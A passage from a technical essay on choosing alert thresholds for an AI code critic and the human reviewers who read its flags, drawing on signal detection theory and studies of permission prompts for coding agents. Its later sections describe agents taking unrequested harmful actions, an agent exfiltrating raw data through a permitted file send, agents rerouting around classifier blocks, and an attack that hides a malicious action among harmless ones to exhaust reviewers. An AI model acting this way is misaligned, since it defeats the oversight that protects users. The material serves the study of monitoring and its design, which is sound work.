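The new threshold is better than the old one, even though it misses more than half of the errors. The old threshold would catch 8 more errors but add about 1,450 false alarms, or about 180 for each extra error caught, and the team accepts only 50. The total loss would be 1,764 at the old threshold, 717 at the new one, and 1,000 with no critic. A team that kept its old threshold after errors became rarer would therefore do better to switch the critic off.

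The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* shows the same effect for a slow-growing cancer. Early detection adds half a year of life, and a false positive takes away a twentieth of a year. When the share of people with the disease falls from 10% to 1%, R rises from 0.9 to 9.9. At the best threshold, the hit rate falls from 80% to 42%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 17% to 1%.

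This argument assumes that each miss does as much harm as before. If the remaining errors are rare but ten times as harmful, M / A is 500, R is back near 1, and the threshold should stay where it was. A team that has eliminated its common, mild errors should therefore re-estimate M before raising the threshold.

A low hit rate at the best threshold can also mean that the critic is too weak for the job. At the same base rate of 0.2%, a critic with a d' of 3 would have a best threshold of 2.27. It would catch 77% of the errors with fewer false alarms and halve the total cost. A critic with a d' of 0.7 would have a best threshold of 3.6 and catch only about one error in 600, so following the rule would amount to not using the critic.

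The cost of running the critic can determine whether it is worth using. At a base rate of 0.2%, the example's critic reduces the total cost from 1,000 to 717 over 10,000 reviews, a saving equivalent to 283 false alarms. If a false alarm takes half an hour of an engineer's time, the critic saves about 50 seconds per change, and it loses money if running it costs more than that time is worth. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI systems that check citations, similarly found that language models cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools and were worth the expense only where false citations were common or where people later filtered out the false alarms.

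### Working from measured settings

A team that has measured its critic at several settings does not need the standard model. Suppose the team has tried four sets of instructions on 200 changes with flaws and 5,000 without. The table applies the measured rates to 10,000 new changes, again counting a miss as 50 false alarms.

| Instruction | H | F | Total cost at p = 2% | Total cost at p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
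| Report only certain errors | 30% | 0.5% | 7,049 | 750 |
| Report likely errors | 55% | 2% | 4,696 | 650 |
| Report possible errors | 75% | 12% | 3,676 | 1,448 |
| Report anything suspicious | 85% | 35% | 4,930 | 3,643 |

At a base rate of 2%, the best instruction is to report possible errors. Compared with reporting only likely errors, it catches 40 more errors and adds 980 false alarms, or about 25 per extra error caught, which is within the team's limit of 50. Reporting anything suspicious would add about 113 false alarms per extra error. At a base rate of 0.2%, the best instruction is to report only likely errors, because reporting possible errors too would add about 250 false alarms per extra error.

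Calculating the total cost of every setting is safer than moving along the list until a step looks too expensive, because the team could stop at a poor setting and miss a good one further along. The lowest measured cost will tend to be slightly below that setting's true cost, because luck in the test helps determine which setting comes out lowest. Testing the chosen setting again on fresh changes corrects for this.

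### Swets's case for explicit thresholds

John Swets, who helped spread signal detection theory in the 1960s, spent much of his later career arguing that institutions should choose their thresholds openly. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992), he observed that many important fields did not even appreciate the idea of fitting a threshold to the situation, citing HIV tests and inspections of aircraft for dangerous flaws as examples.

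The HIV tests measured a physical quantity in blood, and each manufacturer chose its own cutoff. Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for these choices. One widely used test detected 95% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17%, and another detected 92% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, so their rates differed mainly because of the cutoffs.

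The manufacturers had set these cutoffs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. The cutoffs stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, although a false alarm now meant frightening a healthy person and testing them again. They also stayed the same across groups with very different infection rates, from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If a false alarm and a missed infection are equally bad, this difference in infection rates alone moves R from about 3,000 to near 1.

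At the published rates, the more lenient test caught 3 more of every 100 infected people and wrongly flagged 12 more of every 100 healthy ones, a slope of 0.25. At the methadone clinics, the extra catches were worth it if a missed infection was at least 5 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio had to be more than 13,000 among low-risk donors, so a single cutoff was unlikely to be right for both groups.

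The harm from an error can change too. By October 2000, Swets and colleagues were arguing that better treatments had made a diagnosis much more valuable, so doctors should be more willing to order a test.

The aircraft example shows that inspectors apply very different thresholds when nobody sets one for them. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with electrical currents. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to nearly 100%. Some of the spread came from differences in skill, but much of it came from how readily each technician reported a crack. Telling everyone to use a lenient threshold because lives are at stake would not work, since cracks are so rare that this would produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

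These cases show that thresholds were inconsistent and that a calculation could have improved them, but not how much institutions gained by adopting it. Swets and colleagues acknowledge that few people had evaluated methods for setting thresholds. Commercial weather forecasters had been using the formula since the 1970s, but a drug company declined an offer of software that would have let doctors set a suitable cutoff for its test.

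### Other rules and the costs they imply

Many teams choose a threshold without mentioning costs, for instance by limiting false alarms to 1%. Any such threshold is still the best one for some cost ratio, which the team can find by solving the rule for M / A:

M / A = ((1 − p) / p) ÷ slope

In the standard model, the slope is e^(d't − d'²/2). The table applies several common rules to the running example at a base rate of 2%. The last column repeats the calculation at 0.2%.

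| Rule | Threshold | Errors caught (of 200) | False alarms | Implied M / A | Implied M / A at p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 0.99 | 169 | 1,579 | 50 | 50 |
| False-alarm rate at most 1% | 2.33 | 74 | 98 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Hit rate at least 95% | 0.36 | 190 | 3,540 | 178 | 1,812 |
| Exactly 300 flags | 2.04 | 97 | 203 | 6 | 83 |
| Highest Youden's index | 1.00 | 168 | 1,555 | 49 | 499 |
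| Highest F1 | 2.25 | 80 | 119 | 4 | 10 |

Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, a team sets the highest false-alarm rate it can tolerate, then chooses the threshold that catches the most errors within that limit. It can also set a minimum hit rate and then minimise false alarms. Neither version needs a base rate, which helps when nobody can estimate one. The rule makes sense when a contract or regulation sets the limit, or when the system breaks down beyond a certain rate of interruptions. A 1% limit chosen because it sounds strict is hard to defend. In the example, it amounts to treating a serious error as only 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

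**A ceiling with a guarantee.** A threshold that produced 1% false alarms on a test set may produce more in use, simply because of chance in the test set. Conformal risk control adds a safety margin for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that watch a language model's output as it appears. With n labelled sound items, a threshold is acceptable if

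(n / (n + 1)) × observed false-alarm rate + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ limit

and the team uses the most lenient acceptable threshold. With 999 sound changes and a limit of 1%, this allows 9 false alarms in the test. With fewer than 99 sound changes, no threshold qualifies, even one that produces no false alarms.

This guarantee holds on average over possible test sets, so the false-alarm rate at any particular threshold may exceed the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stronger version, which keeps the rate under the limit with, say, 95% confidence. By an exact binomial calculation, the team can then allow only 4 false alarms in 999 sound changes, and it needs at least 299 sound changes to use the method at all. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces such sample-size requirements to earlier work on Neyman-Pearson classification. In the running example, the extra confidence lowers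 the expected number of catches from about 74 to 56.

A guarantee about false alarms does not determine how many errors the critic catches. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small model solving mathematics problems and allowed a false-alarm rate of 30%. A monitor that used a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while one that used the solver's own token probabilities caught about half. The guarantee also holds only if future work resembles the test set.

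The basic method works only for quantities that move in one direction as the threshold changes. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate do, but precision may not, because raising the threshold can remove a correct flag and leave the wrong ones. Total cost falls and then rises. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the method's guarantee can fail badly for such quantities. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that the guarantee nearly holds if the test set is large compared with the number of thresholds tried. The excess over the limit is of the order of √(log m / n) for m thresholds and n test items.

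A ceiling with a guarantee suits a team that must prove to someone else that it meets a limit, but the limit still needs a justification.

If people can read only 300 flags a week, the critic can rank the changes and flag the top 300. This makes sense when the team can't add reviewers in the short run. But the critic then flags 300 changes every week, whether there are no serious errors or a thousand. This method also doesn't show whether 300 is the right number. In the example, the 300th change has a 14% chance of being flawed, far above the break-even probability of 2%, so by its own valuation the team should find more reviewing time.

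**Youden's index** is H − F, and it is highest where the ROC slope is 1. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that maximizing it implies a cost ratio of (1 − p) / p. This makes a miss three times as bad as a false alarm at a base rate of 25%, but only a third as bad at 75%. In the running example, the index gives almost the best threshold only because the team's cost ratio of 50 happens to be close to the implied ratio of 49. At a base rate of 0.2%, it would leave the threshold at 1, but the implied ratio would be 499.

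Smits accepts the index for some health-care uses but objects to using it by default. Weighting misses heavily is reasonable when a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. False alarms should count more than misses if the disease is common and a positive result leads to an invasive procedure. Smits adds that a test needs no cutoff during early development, when the area under the curve is enough.

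The F1 score equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for calibrated probabilities, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. The critic in the example can reach an F1 of 0.40, so to maximise F1 it should flag changes with at least a 20% chance of error. That cutoff catches 80 errors but costs the team nearly twice the minimum.

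Lipton and colleagues' result implies that maximising F1 sets M / A to 2 / F1 − 1. The implied harm of a miss therefore depends on how good the critic is, which makes no sense as a value judgement. They also point out that, when the goal is to maximise F1, whether an item gets flagged depends on the other items in the batch, and a critic that cannot tell good work from bad should flag everything. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) examined 32 performance measures for two properties: whether correct probabilities give the best expected score, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the harm of errors. F1 was the only measure with neither property. It can serve as a rough summary in a benchmark, but a team that can estimate the harm of its critic's errors has no good reason to set a threshold with it.

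### Choosing when the costs are uncertain

A team that is unsure of M / A can calculate the total cost over a range of values instead of arguing about one. For the running example at a base rate of 2%:

| M / A | Best threshold | Cost at best threshold | Cost at t = 0.99 | Cost at t = 2 | Cost with no critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.79 | 1,194 | 1,891 | 1,223 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 1,885 | 2,204 | 2,223 | 4,000 |
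| 50 | 0.99 | 3,141 | 3,141 | 5,223 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 4,297 | 4,703 | 10,223 | 20,000 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 5,527 | 7,827 | 20,223 | 40,000 |

If the true ratio is between 20 and 100, a threshold of 0.99 leads to a loss at most 17% higher than the best threshold would. If the choice is only between 0.99 and 2, the team only has to decide whether a miss is worse than about 20 false alarms. Uncertainty about the base rate affects the threshold in much the same way, because R depends on (1 − p) / p multiplied by A / M. Halving a small base rate changes the threshold about as much as halving the loss from a miss.

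Medical researchers usually draw such a comparison as a decision curve, a method that Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis*. The horizontal axis shows the break-even probability, which they call the threshold probability. The vertical axis shows the net benefit:

net benefit = hits / N − (false alarms / N) × (A / M)

where N is the number of items. At t = 1 and an M / A of 50, the example's critic has 168 hits, minus 1,555 / 50, or 31. Its net benefit is equivalent to catching 137 errors in 10,000 changes with no false alarms at all. The ranking is the same as with expected cost, since net benefit is the saving compared with flagging nothing, divided by M.

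The graph also shows the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing, so it can show that a test is useless to some of the people it is meant for. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example of 100 men who might need a biopsy, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker flags 72 men, including 22 of the 25. For a doctor who accepts 9 needless biopsies per cancer found, the marker's net benefit is 16.4 cancers per 100 men, slightly below the 16.7 from doing a biopsy on everyone. The marker helps only doctors whose threshold probability is above about 11%, which you couldn't tell from its hit rate of 88% and false-alarm rate of 67% alone.

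The same comparison is useful for an AI critic where people now read every change. The critic has to do better than flagging everything, which may be difficult if misses are very harmful.

A decision curve needs only a plausible range of threshold probabilities. In the biopsy example, a urologist justifies a range of 5% to 20%. Below 5%, the risk of cancer would be close to the risk of infection from the biopsy, and above 20%, he cannot imagine many patients refusing the biopsy. A critic with the highest net benefit across the whole range is the right choice regardless of exactly how the team weighs false alarms against missed problems. If two critics' curves cross inside the range, the team has to agree on which side of the crossing its threshold lies.

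Decision curves also reveal poor calibration, which the area under the ROC curve does not measure. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing a model's probabilities by 10. The model would still rank patients as well as before, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

### The objection that nobody can know the costs

Every threshold implies a number for how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so a team that finds such numbers arbitrary cannot avoid them by choosing a threshold that "looks right". In the running example, a threshold of 2 implies that a miss is 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 3 implies a ratio of 0.9, which would make a serious error slightly less harmful than a needless flag. In response to medical researchers who raise the same objection, *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* recommends calculating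 the implied ratio as a check, in case it is "patently absurd". Vickers and colleagues argue that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, the model cannot guide a decision at all.

The implied ratio depends on estimates of the base rate and ROC curve, which may be wrong. If the base rate in the example could be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.9%, a threshold of 2 implies a ratio between about 3 and 13. Even 13 is far below 50, so a team willing to accept 50 false alarms to prevent one miss can still tell that its threshold is too high.

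A better objection is that the rule treats the harm from errors as additive. It assumes that the thousandth false alarm does as much harm as the first, and that a flag on a flawed change leads someone to fix it. Neither assumption holds if engineers stop reading flags carefully because most of them are wrong. The harm from each false alarm and the chance that a flagged flaw gets fixed then depend on the threshold, so the formula gives only a starting point.

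## Allowing for the people who read the flags

The threshold of 0.99 in the running example rests on the assumption that every flag on a flawed change leads to a repair. But an engineer decides whether to believe each flag, so the team stops an error only if the critic flags it and the engineer agrees. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms. They treated the alarm and the operator as two detectors watching noisy, partly overlapping evidence. They showed that the setting at which the alarm performs best by itself, which designers usually chose, is not the best one for the alarm and the operator together, and that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

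### The best threshold for the critic and reviewer together

Four quantities describe the reviewer:

- h is the chance that the reviewer confirms a correct flag.
- f is the chance that the reviewer accepts a false one.
- r is the cost of reading a flag.
- W is the cost of acting on a false flag, for instance by rewriting sound code.

M now stands for the whole loss from an error that nobody stops, because r covers the reading time separately. A flag on a flawed change costs r and prevents the loss M with probability h, so on average it gains hM − r. A flag on a sound change costs r, plus W with probability f, or r + fW on average. Putting these two amounts in place of M and A in the earlier rule, the critic should flag a change when its likelihood ratio exceeds

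((1 − p) / p) × (r + fW) / (hM − r)

If the unit of cost is the reading of one flag, r is 1. M stays at 50 and the base rate at 2%. Suppose that acting on a false flag costs 10, and that a careful reviewer confirms 90% of correct flags and accepts 5% of false ones. The required likelihood ratio is then 49 × 1.5 / 44, or 1.67, which gives a threshold of 1 + ln(1.67) / 2, or 1.26. If the reviewer confirms only 13.6% of correct flags, a figure from an experiment described below, the required ratio rises to 12.7 and the threshold to 2.27. The table shows each arrangement's results on the example's 10,000 changes, at its own best threshold.

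| Who acts on the flags | Best threshold | Flags | Errors stopped (of 200) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer (h = 0.9) | 1.26 | 1,178 | 139 | 4,747 |
| Half-attentive reviewer (h = 0.5) | 1.56 | 716 | 67 | 7,657 |
| Inattentive reviewer (h = 0.136) | 2.27 | 193 | 11 | 9,714 |
| Nobody reads, and every flag takes effect | 2.14 | 247 | 89 | 7,142 |
| No critic | – | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

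When every flag takes effect without review, each false flag carries a penalty of 10, so the critic has to be strict. A careful reviewer cuts that penalty to 1.5 on average, which lets the critic flag nearly five times as many changes. Together, the critic and reviewer stop 69% of the errors and wrongly act on 0.5% of the sound changes, which is about what a single critic with a d' of 3.1 could do.

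Flags are worth little when the reviewer is inattentive. Even at its best threshold, the critic then lowers the total cost by only 3%. If the team kept the threshold at 0.99, its engineers would read about 1,750 flags and the total cost would be about 11,400, which is higher than with no critic. Once h falls below r / M, which is 2% here, no flag is worth reading, however strong the evidence.

The break-even probability also rises, from 3.3% with the careful reviewer to 21% with the inattentive one. The login change that scored 1.4 had a 4.3% chance of being flawed, so the critic should flag it to the careful reviewer but not to the inattentive one.

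The values of h and f should describe flags near the threshold, because changing the threshold adds or removes only those flags. Reviewers who confirm 90% of correct flags overall may confirm only half of the borderline ones, where the defect is subtle and the critic's explanation is weak. In that case, the best threshold is closer to 1.56 than to 1.26.

### How people respond to false alarms

The calculation treats h as fixed, but people adjust to the alarms they get. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on this with 256 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm checked containers of the finished product while the students also worked out orders for chemicals. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied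 the share of faulty containers between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

In the first experiment, the students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and on nearly all of them when 70% or more were true. Of the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring alarms was sensible here because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, but it would be a bad response to alarms about errors that are 50 times as harmful as a wasted check.

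The second experiment let students check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished, and students kept checking nearly all the alarms even when nine in ten were false. Checking took time from their other work. In the three groups with the most false alarms, students completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference, but adding a third task had a larger effect. Among the 12 students in the busiest group with the fewest true alarms, three ignored more than 90% of them.

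These results are fairly encouraging for code review, where an engineer can usually check a flag. People won't necessarily ignore a critic with 10% precision if its flags are easy to check and they have time to check them. But the students were paid, worked in blocks of about thirteen minutes, and had a check that always gave the right answer. An engineer has to keep reading flags for months, and may spend an hour on one and still be unsure.

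Somewhat higher precision may prevent most of the trouble. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and others in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and slowly when only 25% were. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested two thresholds for a cockpit alert that warned of nearby aircraft, with 12 student pilots at each. The higher threshold produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and the lower one produced four false alarms for every miss. With the lower threshold, pilots took up to a second longer to respond in some conditions, but they told conflicts from harmless traffic much better (a d' of 3.4 against 1.9) and steered more accurately.

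Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement, and because they compared two small groups, some of it may be due to chance. They also warned against applying the result to much lower thresholds, since about 70% of their alerts were still true. Few critics of rare errors will reach a precision of 70%. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about collision warnings in cars and added that drivers dislike false ones. In Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments on the same kind of display, more false alarms had the opposite effect on other work, leading to worse steering and poorer memory.

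A team measuring h should not count every unanswered flag as ignored. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) describes air traffic controllers who had dealt with a problem before the alert, or who waited for more information before acting. An engineer may likewise leave a flag open because a fix is already under way elsewhere.

### Trusting the critic's silence

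Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on as normal when it is silent). False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and misses mainly weaken reliance. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students checked almost none of the containers that the alarm had passed when 98% of those verdicts were right, but about 40% when 93% were right. When students also had a third task to do, they checked only about 9% at the 93% level, so being busier made them rely more on the alarm's silence.

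When serious errors are rare, engineers have little reason to doubt the changes a critic passes. At a threshold of 1.26, the example's critic passes 8,822 changes, of which 46 contain a serious error. An engineer who checked 100 of the passed changes would more likely than not find nothing wrong, and might reasonably stop checking, which would let the 46 faulty changes reach users.

The threshold should allow for how people respond to the critic. Let g be the chance that somebody finds an error in an unflagged change without the critic's help. A flag on a flawed change gains only (h − g)M − r, because people would have caught some of those errors anyway. If g is 30% and the reviewer is careful, the best threshold is 1.47. If engineers trust the critic too much and stop reading unflagged changes, g falls to zero and the best threshold falls to 1.26, which is a reason to flag more readily.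 If they ignore its flags, that is a reason to flag less.

### How reliable an aid has to be

A poor enough aid makes people perform worse than they would alone. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) compared 35 results from 16 studies and estimated that this happens below about 70% reliability, with a 95% interval of 63% to 77%. Reliability here means the share of the aid's verdicts that are right. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with stricter criteria and a better measure of effect size. They estimated 65% from 12 studies, with a wider interval of 39% to 72%.

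The evidence for the lower limit on reliability is thin. Only 2 of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse on any measure, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point. They also found no dependable link between an aid's precision and its benefit.

Reliability in this sense is just accuracy, which is a poor guide for a critic of rare errors. The example's critic easily exceeds 70% accuracy at t = 1, although nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Rein and colleagues had the same problem assessing a system that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It passed the 65% mark when they counted every case where it correctly gave no alert, and failed when they counted none of them. A team should estimate whether its own reviewers do better with the critic than without it, rather than rely on a general minimum.

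People can also get too little from a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, volunteers used an aid with a d' of 3 that gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. The study compared their results with several models of how well a person could combine the aid's evidence with their own. The volunteers performed close to the level of the least efficient models and markedly worse than pairs of people working together. Improving the critic will not help much if its readers discount what it reports.

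### People approving an agent's commands

The largest recent test of this kind of attention concerns permission prompts, where a coding agent asks a person before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, though nothing dangerous ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

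Those rates have large effects on the best threshold. With the other values from the running example, if a reviewer confirms 17% of correct flags, the best threshold is 2.14 and the break-even probability is 17%. If the reviewer confirms only 5%, they rise to 2.95 and 50%. A flag is then worth showing only if it is more likely right than wrong, so a reviewer this tired would justify the strong preference for precision that costs alone could not justify for OpenAI's code reviewer.

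The testers in the experiment may have been less careful than developers usually are, because they worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is between different people, and those who clicked fastest may have reached 50 prompts soonest. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The comparison gives catch rates for dangerous commands but no false-alarm rates, though the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in the company's earlier test.

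Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could mean that they click carelessly or that most commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention. Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic re-graded, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

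The experiment also shows that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Having a tester review every command that the classifier let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Sorkin and Woods allowed for such shared errors by modelling the alarm and the operator as partly correlated. A second check adds most when it uses evidence that the first one lacked, such as a test the critic did not run.

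### When more flags stop fewer errors

When people can't examine every flag, lowering the threshold can reduce the number of errors they catch. Suppose the engineers in the running example can carefully examine 300 flags, in order of arrival, and dismiss the rest unread. They confirm 90% of the correct flags they examine. At a threshold of 3, the critic raises 45 flags and the engineers catch 29 errors. At 2.04, it raises 300 flags and they catch 87. At 0.99, it raises about 1,750 flags, 169 of them correct, but the engineers examine only a sixth of all the flags and catch 26 errors.

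*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a more gradual decline. A language model and some fixed rules scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. The system sent every action above a cutoff score to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the cutoff and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either unreviewed or approved by the reviewer.

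| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangers that pass at the best share | Dangers that pass when everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 falls to the minimum catch rate, one danger in five, after 65 reviews. If the system sends all 125 actions for review, almost half of them are reviewed at that rate. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a second simulation, when the system sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the system sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100.

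Turan states that the peak in safety follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The curve assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect and takes no breaks. Anthropic's testers started with a catch rate of about 17%, so most of their failures happened before they could have grown tired. Sending such people fewer prompts might raise their catch rate a little, but it could not bring it close to the perfect rate that Turan assumes at the start.

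*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also suggests that the number of prompts is only part of the problem. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to approve or block each action, some left the decisions to an automatic reviewer, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Yet the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group than in the group asked about every action. The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and people had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

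Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show which feature caused the difference. Fatigue is unlikely to explain mistakes made within 18 prompts. A team should therefore measure what share of errors its reviewers catch at different flag volumes before assuming that fewer flags will make them more careful. It can do this as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a known error that can't do any damage.

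### Making better use of the reviewer

People sometimes make poor decisions because a prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents mishandling users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 systems it compared ask people about single commands or calls, which can look harmless out of context.

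*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts help. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, which is a permitted action, but it has filled the file with raw invoice rows. The researchers showed 80 volunteers such requests in one of four formats and collected 960 decisions. When the prompt gave a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the harmless ones. When it gave the user's original limits, the relevant history and a statement of the combined effect, they approved 24% and 86%, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

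Most of the drop in unsafe approvals probably came from the extra information. A plain chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop from organising those facts could have been due to chance. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which may have kept people more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

These results supply measured values for the threshold formula. The fuller prompt raises h, the share of correct flags that people confirm, from 0.45 to 0.76, and f, the share of false flags that they accept, from 0.08 to 0.14. It also takes longer to read. If the reading cost is 1 for the fuller prompt and 0.5 for the short one, these effects nearly cancel out in the threshold, and the best threshold in the running example hardly changes, at 1.54 and 1.58. The total cost still falls by about 17%, from 7,827 to 6,458. A team can therefore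 gain a good deal by improving what reviewers see, even without changing the critic's threshold.

**Graded alerts** show how strong the evidence is. A single threshold of 1 gives the example's engineers 1,723 flags that all look alike, 10% of which are correct. If the critic marks flags above 2 as "likely" and the rest as "possible", 31% of the 323 likely flags are correct, compared with 5% of the 1,400 possible ones. Engineers who are short of time can then read only the likely flags.

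Experiments on whether graded alerts help people have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe cite a study by Sorkin and others in which graded alerts helped people respond to alarms during a difficult task, and another in which they made visual searches more accurate. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, three-level alerts brought no general benefit and sometimes slowed pilots down or worsened their steering. In Colcombe's dissertation, grades also did not offset the harm from a lower threshold. Manzey and colleagues recommend graded alerts mainly where operators cannot check an alarm themselves. People can check flagged code themselves, so grades would probably help them mainly in deciding what to read first, and two levels are likely to be enough.

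**Ranking** puts the strongest flags at the top of the list. In the example where engineers can read 300 changes carefully, they stopped 26 errors when they took flags in order of arrival at a threshold of 0.99. If they started with the highest scores, they would read the same 300 changes that a threshold of 2.04 selects, and would stop 87 errors. Ranking therefore makes setting the threshold too low much less harmful. It works only when flags can wait, so it suits a daily batch of code changes better than an agent that needs an answer before its next step.

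**A daily limit** keeps the list short enough for people to read carefully. The team should base it on measured catch rates, and also drop any flag below the break-even probability so that reviewers don't have to fill a quota on a quiet day. As with the earlier cap of 300 flags, if the list regularly reaches its limit, that is a reason to find more reviewers.

When a person has to approve each flagged action, careless approval lets dangerous ones through. **Blocking by default** means that a flagged action stays blocked unless someone releases it, so carelessness leaves some sound work blocked instead. With the running example's costs, blocking every flagged action with no reviewer gives a total cost of 7,142, compared with 9,714 with an inattentive reviewer and 4,747 with a careful one. The advantage depends on W, the cost of each wrongful block. If W were 50 instead of 10, automatic blocking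 would save only about 930 compared with having no critic, down from about 2,860.

When the classifier blocks an action, Anthropic's agent usually finds another route, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. A person then decides on the actions for which the agent has found no acceptable alternative. A team that uses such a fallback should show this person the earlier blocks and the reasons for them.

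## Using a quick critic followed by a careful one

A critic can flag more readily when a careful reviewer checks its flags, and that reviewer can be another AI critic. A team can have a quick, cheap critic check every change and flag anything mildly suspicious, then send only the flagged changes to a slower, more expensive critic that makes the final decision. Public health programmes have long tested for HIV in this way. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that they first use a test that misses few infections, then confirm positive results with a test that raises few false alarms. The second test can be expensive because few people need it.

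### The arithmetic of two checks

A change gets a final flag only if both critics flag it. Let H₁ and F₁ be the quick critic's hit and false-alarm rates, and let H₂ and F₂ be the careful critic's rates on the changes that reach it. Then

H = H₁ × H₂

F = F₁ × F₂

The likelihood ratio of a final flag, H / F, is therefore the product of the two critics' likelihood ratios. The careful critic always removes some hits, so it helps only if it also removes enough false alarms to make up for the lost hits.

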